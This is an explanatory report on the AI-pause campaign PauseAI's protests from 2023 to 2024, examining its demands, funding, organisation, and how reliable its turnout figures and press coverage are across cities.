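# PauseAI's international protests, 2023 to 2025: turnout, press coverage and claimed results

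## What PauseAI is and how its protests are organised

PauseAI is a campaign, run mostly by volunteers, that asks governments to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. Over the next two and a half years, its supporters protested outside AI companies, ministries and parliaments. Three times they protested in several countries at once, each time close to the date of a government summit on AI.

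### The open letter and the demand

In March 2023, two months before PauseAI was founded, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter to all AI laboratories. It asked them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. The philosophy news site Daily Nous reprinted the text in *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). The signatories wanted a public pause that outsiders could verify and that every key actor joined. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols.

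It is unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" means for a system that nobody has built yet. The institute said in *FAQs about FLI's open letter calling for a pause* that the total amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for the resulting model's power, so a pause could cover all runs above some threshold.

Meindertsma put his job on hold to start PauseAI, according to the group's *About Us*. He had worried about the subject since reading *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. His group kept the word "pause" but asked for much more than the letter, which was addressed to companies first and set a minimum term of six months. PauseAI asks governments for a pause with no fixed term, in which training resumes only when a condition is met.

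PauseAI (2024) spelled out that condition in a proposal dated 9 October 2024. All member states of the United Nations would sign a treaty, which would set up an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body that inspects nuclear facilities. A developer would need the agency's approval for any training run above a certain size. The proposal gives one billion parameters as an example, parameters being the adjustable numbers that a model acquires in training. For general systems beyond GPT-4 the rule is stricter, and nobody may train one unless its safety can be guaranteed. A model falls under this rule if it meets any one of three tests:

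- it has more than a trillion parameters;
- its training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, that is, single steps of arithmetic;
- its developers can expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

An inspector could check the size and computation tests, but the test of expected capability relies on a forecast. For enforcement, the proposal lists chip tracking, data-centre inspections, energy monitoring and incentives for whistleblowers, and notes that the supply chain for AI chips is highly centralised. Releasing a model to the public would need separate approval after testing for dangerous capabilities. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would not be covered.

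The word "pause" is slightly misleading, because the proposal allows that the safety problem may be unsolvable, in which case training should never resume. Even a controllable superintelligence would have to stay under democratic control. Four months later, PauseAI (2025) reworded its headline demand to ask for a "temporary pause" on "the most powerful general AI systems". The new wording no longer named GPT-4, so the demand would cover newer systems as the technology advanced.

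The proposal says that single countries, the United States above all, can and should act at once. It does not expect any of them to hold back for long while rivals carry on, which is why the group cares so much about summits. In PauseAI's *Why we need AI Safety Summits* the reasoning is that a real pause takes a treaty, and a treaty takes governments meeting in person. Its original aim was to get one government to host such a meeting. Three took place in the period:

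- Bletchley Park, England, 1–2 November 2023: 28 countries signed a declaration acknowledging risks from AI.
- Seoul, 21–22 May 2024: sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises on testing and transparency.
- Paris, February 2025: France renamed the meeting the "AI Action Summit", and PauseAI expected safety to be one track of five.

### Who organises what, and who pays

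PauseAI Global, the international organisation, runs the website and social media accounts, according to PauseAI's organisation page. PauseAI's *Legal Information* gives 13 February 2024 as the founding date of the Dutch foundation behind PauseAI Global, so a volunteer network with no foundation organised the 2023 protests. Three unpaid board members, including Meindertsma as chair, manage the money. Maxime Fournes, who had built up the French chapter, became chief executive after a change of leadership in December 2025.

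National chapters handle local groups, lobbying and press work in their own countries. Most consist of volunteers. According to PauseAI's guide for national groups, the central organisation gives them small grants, coaching, flyers and posters, an onboarding system for newcomers, and a common strategy that each chapter may adapt. PauseAI UK, led by Joseph Miller, ran the London protests, and PauseAI Global paid the UK chapter's staff and expenses throughout the period.

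PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation with its own leadership and budget, and it cooperates only informally with the other PauseAI groups. This is not obvious from PauseAI's website, where the "About Us" page lists Elmore among the leaders of national chapters. When an American city is listed for an international protest day, PauseAI US may therefore have organised the protest there, without direction or funding from PauseAI Global.

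PauseAI's mid-2026 funding appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (da Rui and Fournes, 2026), reports a small budget of under $600,000 in total since 2023, or roughly $200,000 a year. This is the organisation's own figure. The foundation's first bookkeeping year ran from February 2024 to the end of 2025, and its annual report was due within six months of that, so outsiders had no annual accounts to check while the protests were going on. About two years after its founding, PauseAI announced a grant from the institute behind the open letter and advertised four paid posts. Its donation page says that donations pay for protests, volunteer stipends, travel, venues and support for chapters, among other things.

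Funding for PauseAI US is separate from that total. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer post for potential donors, Elmore budgeted $260,000 a year for salaries alone. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a separate grant of $200,000 to her organisation.

Da Rui and Fournes wrote that PauseAI Global's money would run out in October 2026, and that it needed at least $300,000 a year to keep its executive team. PauseAI UK, which by then had to raise its own funds, reported having enough for about three months of minimal spending. The campaign continued after October. Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*, reported on 6 November that the French chapter was calling a march from the American embassy to the Chinese one. *Das könnte das Ende der Menschheit sein*, an interview in Berliner Zeitung, describes the German group joining protests on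 14 November, in 17 cities by the group's own count. *Yapay zeka uzmanından dünyayı sarsacak uyarı*, an article in the Turkish daily Sabah, quotes Fournes that month as head of PauseAI.

PauseAI Global's finances remain unclear. Chapters now raise their own money, so a march in Paris is weak evidence about them. It is also unclear whether new grants or lower spending kept the central organisation going past October. At the end of November, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) described grassroots groups as very underfunded compared with other kinds of AI safety work.

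### How a protest is made

A PauseAI protest starts with one volunteer. In its protest guide, PauseAI advises the volunteer to find the nearest local group, or start one, and to raise the plan on its Discord server, a set of online chat channels where most of the coordination happens. To start a group, according to PauseAI's guide for local organisers, the volunteer opens a group chat and posts the invitation link on Discord, and moderators then add the group to the website.

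Next, the volunteer picks a place and a date. The guide suggests a company headquarters, a parliament or a ministry, depending on the message, and preferably a day with a relevant event there. The protest then gets a page on the PauseAI website. For an international protest day, the organiser can simply add a city to the existing page, which is how the long lists of cities arise. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* (2023), published a day before the protests of 21 October 2023, listed protests planned at seven locations in six countries, with sign-up links beside the cities.

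People sign up through Luma (an event website), Facebook or a WhatsApp group. The guide says the purpose is to send people updates, and the sign-up pages were not designed to measure turnout.

Organisers then publicise the protest on social media about two weeks ahead and again the day before, hand out flyers near the site, and contact local groups interested in AI safety. They settle on a clear demand, either the pause itself or something narrower, such as asking a particular minister to support it. If they write a press release, they send it to journalists 24 to 48 hours in advance and offer interviews. PauseAI refunds printing costs and may give a small grant for a large prop. It also advises against swearing on placards because the media often will not publish it.

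Participants make eight commitments under the Protesters Code of Conduct on PauseAI's website. They pledge to avoid physical and verbal aggression, treat police and bystanders with respect, obey the law, and follow police instructions unless these conflict with their rights or safety. They also promise to report violations to the organisers or the authorities. The reason given in the code for banning violence is that nothing would undermine the message faster. The code is a personal pledge and lists no penalties for breaking it.

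At the protest, people chant, give speeches and talk to passers-by, and someone films. The guide recommends close-up photographs that "make it feel more crowded". Many campaigns do the same, but this makes organisers' photographs a poor basis for estimating turnout.

Da Rui and Fournes see protests as a way to show politicians how large and serious a constituency is. They describe a member of the European Parliament who hears a good briefing on AI risk, more or less believes it, and does nothing, because acting would use up political capital and no voters have written to her about it. Visible supporters are meant to give her a reason to act. They borrow from Charles Tilly, a scholar of social movements, the idea that political leaders look for worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Elmore says PauseAI US protests and lobbies for a related reason, to show elected officials that there is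 a will to cooperate on not building such systems.

The protest guide puts more weight on the press. It claims that even a one-person protest can have a big impact, especially if it gets some media attention, and that peaceful protests do not backfire. It also counts the friendships that volunteers form as a benefit. These aims conflict somewhat, because five people on a pavement may be enough for a newspaper story, but a politician who counts them could reasonably conclude that very few people support them. Judging the protests therefore requires good head counts as well as press cuttings, and the head counts are the most confusing part of the record.

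### What the figures count

In an invented example, organisers announce protests in ten cities, but the volunteers in two of them drop out, so people gather in eight. The event pages list 240 sign-ups. On the day, local organisers count 130 people across the eight cities. In the largest city, the organiser counts 50 people, while a reporter there estimates 35. A year later, the campaign's website describes the day as "hundreds of protesters in ten cities".

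Ten is the number of planned locations, the cities that organisers named beforehand, so it is not evidence that anyone came. For example, the index of pages on PauseAI's website still includes a protest at the United Nations in New York on 18 July 2023, marked as cancelled. Even where a protest went ahead, only a handful of people may have attended.

The 240 are registrations, which can differ from turnout because some people who register stay at home and others attend without registering. The October 2023 announcement gave both a sign-up page and a Facebook event for London, so adding the two totals could count one person twice. Registrations can also fall short of turnout. PauseAI's event page for a London march in February 2026 showed 92 people going at one point before the event, and the organisers later put attendance at about 300.

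The total of 130 is an attendance estimate, which is of little use without knowing who made it. Using the reporter's figure for the largest city would lower the total to 115. Organisers have an interest in reporting a high number, but they may also have stayed for the whole event when a journalist saw only part of it.

The sentence on the website is an *organiser's later summary*. In the invented case, it reports planned locations as actual ones and 130 people as hundreds, which could happen without anyone lying. Real summaries can also get dates wrong. The "About Us" page says the group's first public action was the protest outside Microsoft's Brussels office, but an older PauseAI list of protests includes pickets in London and San Francisco a few days earlier.

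## The protests of 2023, from Brussels to Bletchley Park

The older list, which PauseAI kept on its website, has fourteen entries for 2023, from a picket at Google DeepMind in May to one at Bletchley Park on 1 November. PauseAI marked two of the entries "not officially PauseAI". All fourteen give a date, and all except the international protest day name a place, but none gives attendance. Head counts exist elsewhere for only four of them, and the highest is 30 to 40 people, in one city on the international protest day.

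### Four pickets in six days

The first protest was in London. PauseAI (2023) announced a lawful picket for 19 to 22 May at the King's Cross offices of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It planned to be at DeepMind on only two of the four days, for two hours at midday on the Friday and three hours on the Monday evening. On the Saturday and Sunday, it planned to stand across town outside Effective Altruism Global, a conference for a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of them worry about AI, so PauseAI meant to recruit there. It demanded a moratorium on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems as capable as people at most mental tasks.

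Alistair Stewart, a graduate student at University College London, organised the protest. He hoped for up to 30 people and wanted to set a precedent for a regular protest, perhaps a weekly one. He planned to print a banner for two people to hold, but not a large batch of placards, because time was short and he was unsure which messages would work best. Instead, he asked people to make their own with cardboard and a marker pen. He also intended to print copies of the Future of Life Institute's open letter to hand out.

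Two people apparently came to the demonstration in King's Cross. Foot recalled it as a "two-man demo" in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*, a June 2025 article about PauseAI in the Islington Tribune. A week later, in the same paper, Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* named the two men as Stewart and Joseph Miller, who later became head of PauseAI UK. Valentine Jones wrote in *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*, from February 2025, that they set up a table with a PauseAI banner and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies.

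All three articles appeared about two years after the event, and none gives the day. They also leave out the weekend at the conference, which may have drawn more people. Two is still a believable number, since one online event page for the picket listed two people as going and two as "maybe", although people could also sign up on Facebook. According to Foot, no other news outlet reported on the protest.

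The San Francisco picket began on Saturday 20 May outside OpenAI's headquarters. PauseAI's *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* (2023) announced a three-day protest to call for an international summit on AI safety. The organisers chose OpenAI because it had the most powerful models, and said they had a lot of respect for its staff. They also billed the picket as the first protest in history about AI safety, although the London picket was due to start a day earlier. No turnout figure is known, and no reporter is known to have attended. PauseAI's list gives only 20 May for this picket, so it is unclear whether anyone was still there on the Monday.

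The Brussels protest is much better documented. On Tuesday 23 May, Microsoft was hosting an event on AI at its premises there. Volpicelli (2023), in *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, a report for Politico, counted five PauseAI members outside. One held a placard with the words "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable." Another, Ruben Dieleman, worked for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch foundation concerned with threats to humanity's survival. A third, who would not give his name, said he was a robotics student. Volpicelli called the demonstration "puny". His article also reported the pickets in London and San Francisco, and is one of the few contemporary confirmations that they took place. PauseAI says Euronews also covered the Brussels protest.

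PauseAI's five protesters targeted Microsoft because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, but they addressed their main demand to governments, particularly the European Union (PauseAI, 2023). They wanted governments to hold a summit on the risks of AI and pause development until society is prepared. In its press release, the group gave its usual reason for wanting a summit, that neither companies nor countries want to be the first to stop.

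The figure on the placard came from a survey. PauseAI wrote in its press release that half of AI researchers saw a 10% or greater chance that superhuman AI would end humanity. The next day, Stewart described what is probably the same survey more carefully to Fortune, saying that 48% of the experts surveyed had given at least a 10% chance to extinction "or other grave threats". The press release therefore attributed the respondents' view to AI researchers in general and left out the other grave threats.

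Stewart was speaking outside University College London on Wednesday 24 May, at the first of the two events that PauseAI's list marks as unofficial. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was giving a talk there during a world tour, and the queue for the 985-seat hall ran down the street. In Fortune, Kahn (2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance*) described "a half-dozen young men" with signs. In The Verge, Vincent (2023, *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause*) reported "a handful of protesters". This is the only protest of the year with known independent estimates from two reporters, and the estimates agree.

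The protesters' demands varied. According to Kahn, protesters used their signs to tell OpenAI to give up on AGI. Stewart asked for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 until researchers had "solved alignment", meaning they had found a way to stop a future superintelligent system from harming humanity. One man with a megaphone accused Altman of having a Messiah complex. Others stopped chanting to talk with people in the queue. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford student who studied existential risk, told Vincent that Altman might be "selling a grift". Futerman said he very much hoped so, presumably because he thought it would be worse if the technology worked.

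Stewart told Kahn that his group was not affiliated with PauseAI, though the two shared many goals. But PauseAI's page for the DeepMind picket, which had ended two days before, named him as the picket's organiser and press contact. *New Pause AI demand for moratorium* (Foot, 2023) described him that October as one of PauseAI's founders in Britain. When Stewart spoke to Kahn, PauseAI was a few weeks old and had no legal form, so membership may not have meant much yet. The six people at the university do not belong in a total for PauseAI, but some of them probably also picketed DeepMind.

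### Summer pickets without a count

PauseAI lists seven protests between June and August, and no head count is known for any of them. PauseAI's list is the only known record of three of them: at the United Nations building in New York on 3 June, in Parliament Square in London on 8 June, and in Melbourne on 16 June. Volpicelli had mentioned in May that a New York protest was being planned, which slightly supports the New York listing. There is also no record of what the protesters asked for in the three cities.

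More is known about the London pickets that followed. On 7 June, about two weeks after Brussels, the British government announced that it would host an AI safety summit in the autumn, so PauseAI needed a new demand. PauseAI (2023) called a two-hour picket for 29 June outside the Office for AI, the government's AI policy unit, to urge the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to pause AI development in Britain before the summit. Sunak had just introduced an AI safety taskforce with £100 million in initial funding, but PauseAI complained that he also wanted it to speed up British AI. The taskforce's new head, Ian Hogarth, had earlier written a Financial Times article titled "We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI".

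PauseAI's case for a British pause is in tension with its Brussels press release, which explained why countries are reluctant to go first. It now argued that Britain should go first, because a national pause would set a precedent and make a global one more likely. Both arguments could be true, since going first could put Britain at a disadvantage and still help everyone else. But PauseAI offered Sunak little reason to accept that disadvantage beyond leadership and caution, and even suggested that Britain and the United States could pause together until the summit.

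Britain held the presidency of the United Nations Security Council in July, which made the Foreign Office in London a sensible place to protest. PauseAI (2023) announced a one-hour picket there on 13 July to urge the Council to pause the largest AI training runs worldwide. A second picket followed on 18 July with the same demand. The Council held its first meeting on AI that day, chaired by the British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, and PauseAI (2023) reported the same day that protesters were outside during the meeting. PauseAI cancelled the companion protest at the UN in New York.

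The Campaign for AI Safety, an allied advocacy group, confirmed in a newsletter that people had gathered on both July dates, again without saying how many. It also advertised the last protest of the summer, a one-hour event at Wijnhaven in The Hague on 11 August. PauseAI includes the event in its list of past protests, but nothing more is known about it.

### Meta's offices in San Francisco

The second unofficial event took place on Friday 29 September outside Meta's building in San Francisco. Holly Elmore, who now leads PauseAI US, organised it. The protesters objected to Meta publishing the weights of its language models. Weights are a model's parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. Most of Meta's rivals kept their weights private and let customers use the models only through an online interface.

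Elmore's announcement, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29)*, called on Meta to stop releasing weights, to take AI risks seriously and to accept responsibility for harm caused by its models. She argued that safety measures are worthless if any user can remove them, and that a company cannot take back a model once it is public. The press notice in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023) contains the same demand for "responsible release".

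This demand was narrower than PauseAI's, since Meta could have met it in full and kept training larger models privately. It was also more disputed among people who work on AI. IEEE Spectrum's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI* noted that others see openness as the only way to make the technology trustworthy. DailyAI added that free models threaten the business of companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft. Altman had nevertheless said at University College London that stopping open-source development would be "a real shame".

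Both outlets reported that protesters gathered, but no head count is known. The Campaign for AI Safety credited the protest to Elmore and did not mention PauseAI in connection with it. It is not clear why PauseAI marked the protest as unofficial. It may have done so because the protest's demand was narrower, or because Elmore was organising on her own account.

### The first international protest day, 21 October

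PauseAI attempted a larger protest on Saturday 21 October, eleven days before the British summit. On its page for the event, PauseAI (2023) made requests of three groups. It asked policymakers to forbid companies from building a superintelligence, and to apply regulations and hardware restrictions before training starts, arguing that a capability is hard to contain once it exists. It asked companies to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle, even if competition kept them from stopping alone. It asked people invited to the summit to put safety ahead of economic growth. In the press release, this became a call to "work towards a ban" on superintelligent AI.

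Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had already said that a pause would be "premature" and that he did not expect the meeting to produce hard controls. Meindertsma replied in PauseAI's press release that he was glad Britain was leading on AI safety but saw too little urgency. He said forecasts for human-level AI had moved from 2055 to 2026 in three years.

The organisers' forum post of 20 October listed protests at seven locations in six countries, while their press release gave the number of countries as eight. The figures come from two different lists, and PauseAI's page contained both.

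| City | Sign-up list | Press release | Known evidence from the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | yes | yes | participants' accounts, 30 to 40 people |
| London | yes | yes | no count; a local paper's preview |
| The Hague | yes | yes | none |
| Melbourne | yes | yes | none |
| Ottawa | yes | yes | none |
| Copenhagen | yes | yes | none |
| Boston | yes | no | none |
| Jerusalem | no | yes | none |
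| Berlin | no | yes | none |

The sign-up list has seven cities, two of them American, in six countries. The press release leaves out Boston and adds Jerusalem and Berlin, for a total of eight cities in eight countries. The two lists cover nine cities between them and share six. The plans for Boston may have fallen through, or PauseAI may have wanted one city per country in a text meant for journalists. One list may also be older than the other, since the page invited readers to add a country of their own. Both lists show only planned locations.

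San Francisco is the only city where people who attended the protest described it afterwards. In the comments under the forum post, a participant wrote that about 30 to 40 people had come. The local organiser answered the same question with photographs and said the protest had gone very well, but gave no number. The participant's estimate is fairly good evidence, because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate and the rest of his account was lukewarm.

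The London protest very probably went ahead too. Foot previewed it in the Westminster Extra the day before, giving the time and place (2 pm in Parliament Square Gardens) and repeating the organisers' description of it as their "biggest protest yet". Stewart told him that he had become slightly more optimistic about politicians and that the British government seemed to take the matter seriously compared with others. The article is not reliable on every point, since it wrongly places the summit at a secret location in London. No report or headcount of the protest itself is known.

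For the other seven cities, the only evidence is general. The Campaign for AI Safety (2023) wrote in its next newsletter that "voices around the world united" on 21 October, and pointed readers to pictures and speeches on LinkedIn, but it gave no city names or turnout. PauseAI's own list of past protests has a single entry for the day, "International protest", which also names no cities. Ottawa differed from the others even in the plans, because another group, Align the World, was organising the protest there.

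San Francisco's turnout was probably far above average, so multiplying it by eight cities, which gives 240 to 320 people, would probably overestimate the total. The same participant estimated that he already knew about 80% of the crowd from the Bay Area's rationalist, effective altruist and AI alignment circles. Few other cities have a community like that to draw on, and the highest earlier count for a PauseAI protest anywhere was five.

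The press release had predicted the largest protest ever for an AI moratorium "by a wide margin". The prediction was probably right, since San Francisco alone drew more people than any earlier protest with a known count, though those protests had drawn only a handful of people. There is no known count for the Meta protest three weeks earlier.

Participants were less sure what the day had achieved. The man who gave the count estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people had walked or driven past in two hours. He thought that perhaps one group in four took a flyer and that passers-by were fairly sympathetic. He did not think PauseAI had yet started a protest movement independent of the circles it came from, and he expected most of the value to come from later growth, if that happened. The organiser put more weight on pictures and video, since most people who heard the message would hear it that way.

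Others in the discussion objected to protesting at all. One critic argued that protests work equally well for good and bad causes, that they tie a movement to positions it may need to change, and that people who understand AI safety should spend the time on research. He also thought that everyone already knew about the problem. Someone else disputed this, having found that people outside the technology world had hardly heard of extinction risk except in films and novels, and would not believe in a near-term danger while nobody seemed angry about it. Another reader, who knew people who go to protests, expected them to find a pause too mild and to ask why the group did not want GPT-4 deleted. If so, this helps explain why the San Francisco crowd was made up so largely of friends.

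### Bletchley Park, 1 November

The last protest of the year was outside the summit itself, at Bletchley Park. PauseAI (2023) repeated the three requests from October word for word but made the headline stronger. In its press release of 21 October, PauseAI had asked governments to work towards a ban on superintelligent AI, but on 1 November it asked them to ban it immediately. On the same page, it called for an "immediate and indefinite pause" on frontier AI research and development. Taken literally, that covers much more than large training runs, since research also includes work on understanding existing models.

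Rowley (2023) went to Bletchley Park for the Islington Tribune and described the visit in *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*. She found rain, road blocks and high metal fences, and could not get near enough to see the grounds. The protesters carried placards reading "Don't race if you don't know how to steer". Rowley noted "tens of police" on foot, bicycles and horses, but did not say how many protesters there were, and no other count is known. PauseAI also mentions coverage in New Scientist on its page.

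Because of where the fences stood, the delegates may never have seen a placard, and the protesters' audience was mainly the press and townspeople. Kabir Kumar, one of the protesters, told Rowley that he wanted his eight-year-old sister to live to be an adult and did not think the world was on track for that. He expected an intelligence greater than ours to use up the resources people need, or to make the planet unliveable without caring, and he doubted that anything agreed at the summit would be enough. John Angus, a local passer-by, was more worried about work. He said there was already none in the town, and he reckoned AI was going to take over.

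Other groups besides PauseAI also campaigned around the summit. The Campaign for AI Safety had a few billboards in London asking for a pause, and Control AI was running a bigger campaign there. Control AI had commissioned a YouGov poll in which 60% of British respondents supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. Any pressure for stricter rules that summit attendees felt could have come from several sources.

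The governments signed their declaration on the first day, during the protest. According to SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023), it was about 1,300 words long, and China signed alongside the United States and Britain. In the official text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories affirm that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible, and acknowledge that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. The declaration is not binding, and the signatories agreed to keep meeting but not to pause anything.

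Meindertsma regarded it as a small first step. He wanted "binding international treaties", and cited as precedents the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, and the ban on blinding laser weapons. The laser ban is perhaps the closer match, because governments agreed to it before any army had used such weapons widely. But neither treaty required its signatories to give up something their largest companies were competing to build.

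## The protests of 2024, from OpenAI's office to thirteen countries

After Bletchley Park, PauseAI did not protest again for more than three months. Its website has pages for only three protests in 2024, in February, May and November, while its list for 2023 has fourteen entries. Reporters went to the first two, so their turnout is better documented than that of most protests the year before. PauseAI also split over tactics in 2024, and two people who had been involved in it founded a separate group, Stop AI.

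### OpenAI and the Pentagon, 12 February

On 10 January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on using its models for "military and warfare" from its usage policy. A week later, TIME reported that OpenAI would take on the Pentagon as a client. PauseAI (2024) gave both events as reasons to protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 12 February, and complained that OpenAI had not announced the policy change. The Pentagon work reportedly concerned cybersecurity (The Decoder, *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office*).

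The organisers demanded that OpenAI end its relationship with the Pentagon and take no military clients. They argued that nobody should trust a company that revises its ethical limits when they become inconvenient. In VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US gave a second example of why OpenAI shouldn't be trusted. She said Sam Altman had boasted in June 2023 that OpenAI's board could fire him, but that in November it couldn't. The board had dismissed him that month, and he was back within days. Elmore concluded that AI companies need external regulation.

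OpenAI could have fully met the demand by giving up one customer and kept training larger models. In this respect the protest resembled the one Elmore had organised at Meta in September. She told VentureBeat that she would be very happy if OpenAI dropped its military work, but her group wanted a global, indefinite pause on frontier development until AGI is safe.

Her co-organiser was Sam Kirchner, who ran a group called No AGI. He did not want anyone to build AGI, and preferred research on whole brain emulation, which means reproducing a human brain's workings in a computer. He worried that if AGI did everything for everyone, people would lose the meaning they find in work, even if the technology never harmed them physically. He called this the psychological threat, and PauseAI included the argument on its own page for the protest. The two groups could protest together because both wanted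 development to stop now, and they did not need to agree on whether it should ever resume. PauseAI US later said that it had done most of the organising.

The protest ran from 4:30 to 6 pm, when OpenAI's staff were going home, and the protesters pleaded with engineers to quit their work on advanced AI. VentureBeat put the turnout at "dozens" and photographed both organisers outside the office. The Decoder also wrote "dozens", but it used a picture from a different protest, so it may well have taken the figure from VentureBeat. PauseAI names Bloomberg and ReadWrite as the other outlets that covered it. No exact count is known, but if "dozens" means at least 24 people, the crowd was probably about as large as the 30 to 40 who had come to PauseAI's San Francisco protest in October.

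PauseAI's page also mentioned a British protest at 4 pm the same day, at a location still to be decided. Its later list of past protests includes only San Francisco for that date, so the British one probably did not happen.

### What PauseAI wanted from Seoul

The second international protest day was Monday 13 May, eight days before the AI summit in Seoul. In an early draft of its page for the day, PauseAI (2024) listed only San Francisco and Berlin, and gave the day as a Saturday. It repeated the three requests from October 2023, to policymakers, companies and people invited to the summit. It also said the matter was urgent because none of the AI safety laws governments were drafting would prevent or delay a superintelligent system.

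By the day of the protests, PauseAI had narrowed its aim to persuading the ministers travelling to Seoul. It wanted them to be "the adults in the room", according to DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024), and to make its proposed international agency the main goal of the meeting.

KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, cited a Reuters report that far fewer people would attend the Seoul summit than had attended the one at Bletchley Park, and that Brazil's government was among those staying away. PauseAI worried that the summit would achieve little. Joep Meindertsma called for an international treaty and said the "22 people inside that room in Seoul" were the only ones with the power to stop the race. Liron Shapira, a PauseAI spokesperson, had the more modest hope that regulators at the summit would set a precedent that companies have no right to release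 ever more advanced AI on their own authority.

Some reporting described the demand as milder than it was. Gordon (2024) wrote in TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* that the protesters would let development continue if companies first agreed to thorough safety evaluations. PauseAI's proposal is stricter, since a developer could agree to an evaluation and still be unable to guarantee that its system is safe. DailyAI gave the threshold as GPT-4, while KQED described it as systems "more powerful than ChatGPT". OpenAI has run ChatGPT on several models, so the name does not define a limit.

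The summit did not open treaty talks, though companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments there.

### London and San Francisco on 13 May

The London protesters gathered outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to Gordon, they hoped to attract policymakers' attention. The department was a sensible choice because it was responsible for AISI, the government institute that tests frontier models, and Britain was co-hosting the Seoul summit. In 2023, PauseAI's London groups had mostly picketed a company, the Foreign Office and a small policy unit.

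Gordon, who photographed the protest, counted "20 or so" protesters, who chanted "stop the race, it's not safe". Reynolds (2024) also put the London crowd at about 20 in Wired's *Protesters Are Fighting to Stop AI, but They're Split on How to Do It*. Because two reporters gave similar counts, this is one of the most reliable figures in PauseAI's early history.

The people Gordon interviewed had different reasons for coming. Gideon Futerman, the Oxford student who had talked to The Verge outside Altman's London talk a year earlier, said in a speech that AI companies could not be trusted, given how they treated their workers and that they were "literally stealing" other people's work to train their models. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, had lost work since ChatGPT came out, which saddened her because she loved writing. But she said she came mainly because she feared more dangerous systems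 to come, and that experts' warnings were not getting through to the public. Anthony Bailey accepted that new AI systems could bring benefits. He worried that, unless someone persuaded them of the danger, companies would naturally build the systems people could most easily lose control of, because those were also the most valuable commercially.

Only some of these complaints are reasons for a pause on frontier training. A pause would not bring back Steele's clients, since the models that had reduced demand for her work were already on sale. It also would not pay the writers and artists whose work Futerman said the companies had taken. A campaign of this size may not be able to choose people by their reasons for coming, and Steele at least held both views.

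Gordon also included a critic, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said the previous December that people were exploiting fear of AI and risked scaring the public away from it. Scientists had not reached a consensus, but the protesters could cite Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who think AI could lead to human extinction and who, like LeCun, are known as "godfathers" of deep learning.

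In San Francisco, "about a dozen" protesters stood outside OpenAI's headquarters on Monday morning, according to KQED. One sign read "When in doubt, pause", and another said staff should quit and trust their conscience. Shapira told KQED that AI companies were only a few steps away from a system more intelligent than humanity, that nobody knew how to control such a system, and that there would be no turning back. He wanted more research before the companies went further. Prominent resignations followed at OpenAI later that week, but the timing alone is not evidence that the protest was connected to them.

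While the protesters were outside, OpenAI announced GPT-4o in an online broadcast. The new model responded faster than its predecessor and could handle sound and video, including reading a person's mood from their face. The announcement was a vivid example of the race the protesters were complaining about, but it was also a much bigger news story than the protest. KQED's headline mentioned OpenAI's update before the protest. OpenAI did not answer KQED's request for comment on the protest.

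The May protest drew a dozen people, down from "dozens" in February and 30 to 40 the previous October. The timing may explain some of the drop, since the May protest was on a Monday morning, while the October one was on a Saturday and the February one at the end of a working day.

### Thirteen countries and small crowds

Gordon reported protests in thirteen countries and named six: the United States, Britain, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. DailyAI reported fourteen cities and named four. The two totals are consistent, because San Francisco and New York are both in the United States, which leaves twelve cities for the other twelve countries.

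| City | Why it is on the list | What is confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| London | two reporters' accounts | protest held, about 20 people |
| San Francisco | local news report | protest held, about a dozen people |
| New York | named in a press report the next day | no count |
| Sydney | named in a press report the next day | no count |
| São Paulo | named in a press report the next day | no count |
| Berlin | in PauseAI's early plans; press reports name only Germany | neither the city nor a count |
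| A city in Norway | a press report names the country | neither the city nor a count |
| Seven cities in seven other countries | needed to reach the totals | nothing |

Gordon was in London, so she cannot have seen the protests in the other twelve countries. DailyAI's article quotes PauseAI's website and X posts, and contains no observations from any of the fourteen cities. Both totals probably came from the organisers, who may have been counting planned locations. PauseAI later listed the thirteen countries among its milestones, naming the same six countries as Gordon in the same order. It may have copied them from TIME, in which case the milestone is not additional evidence.

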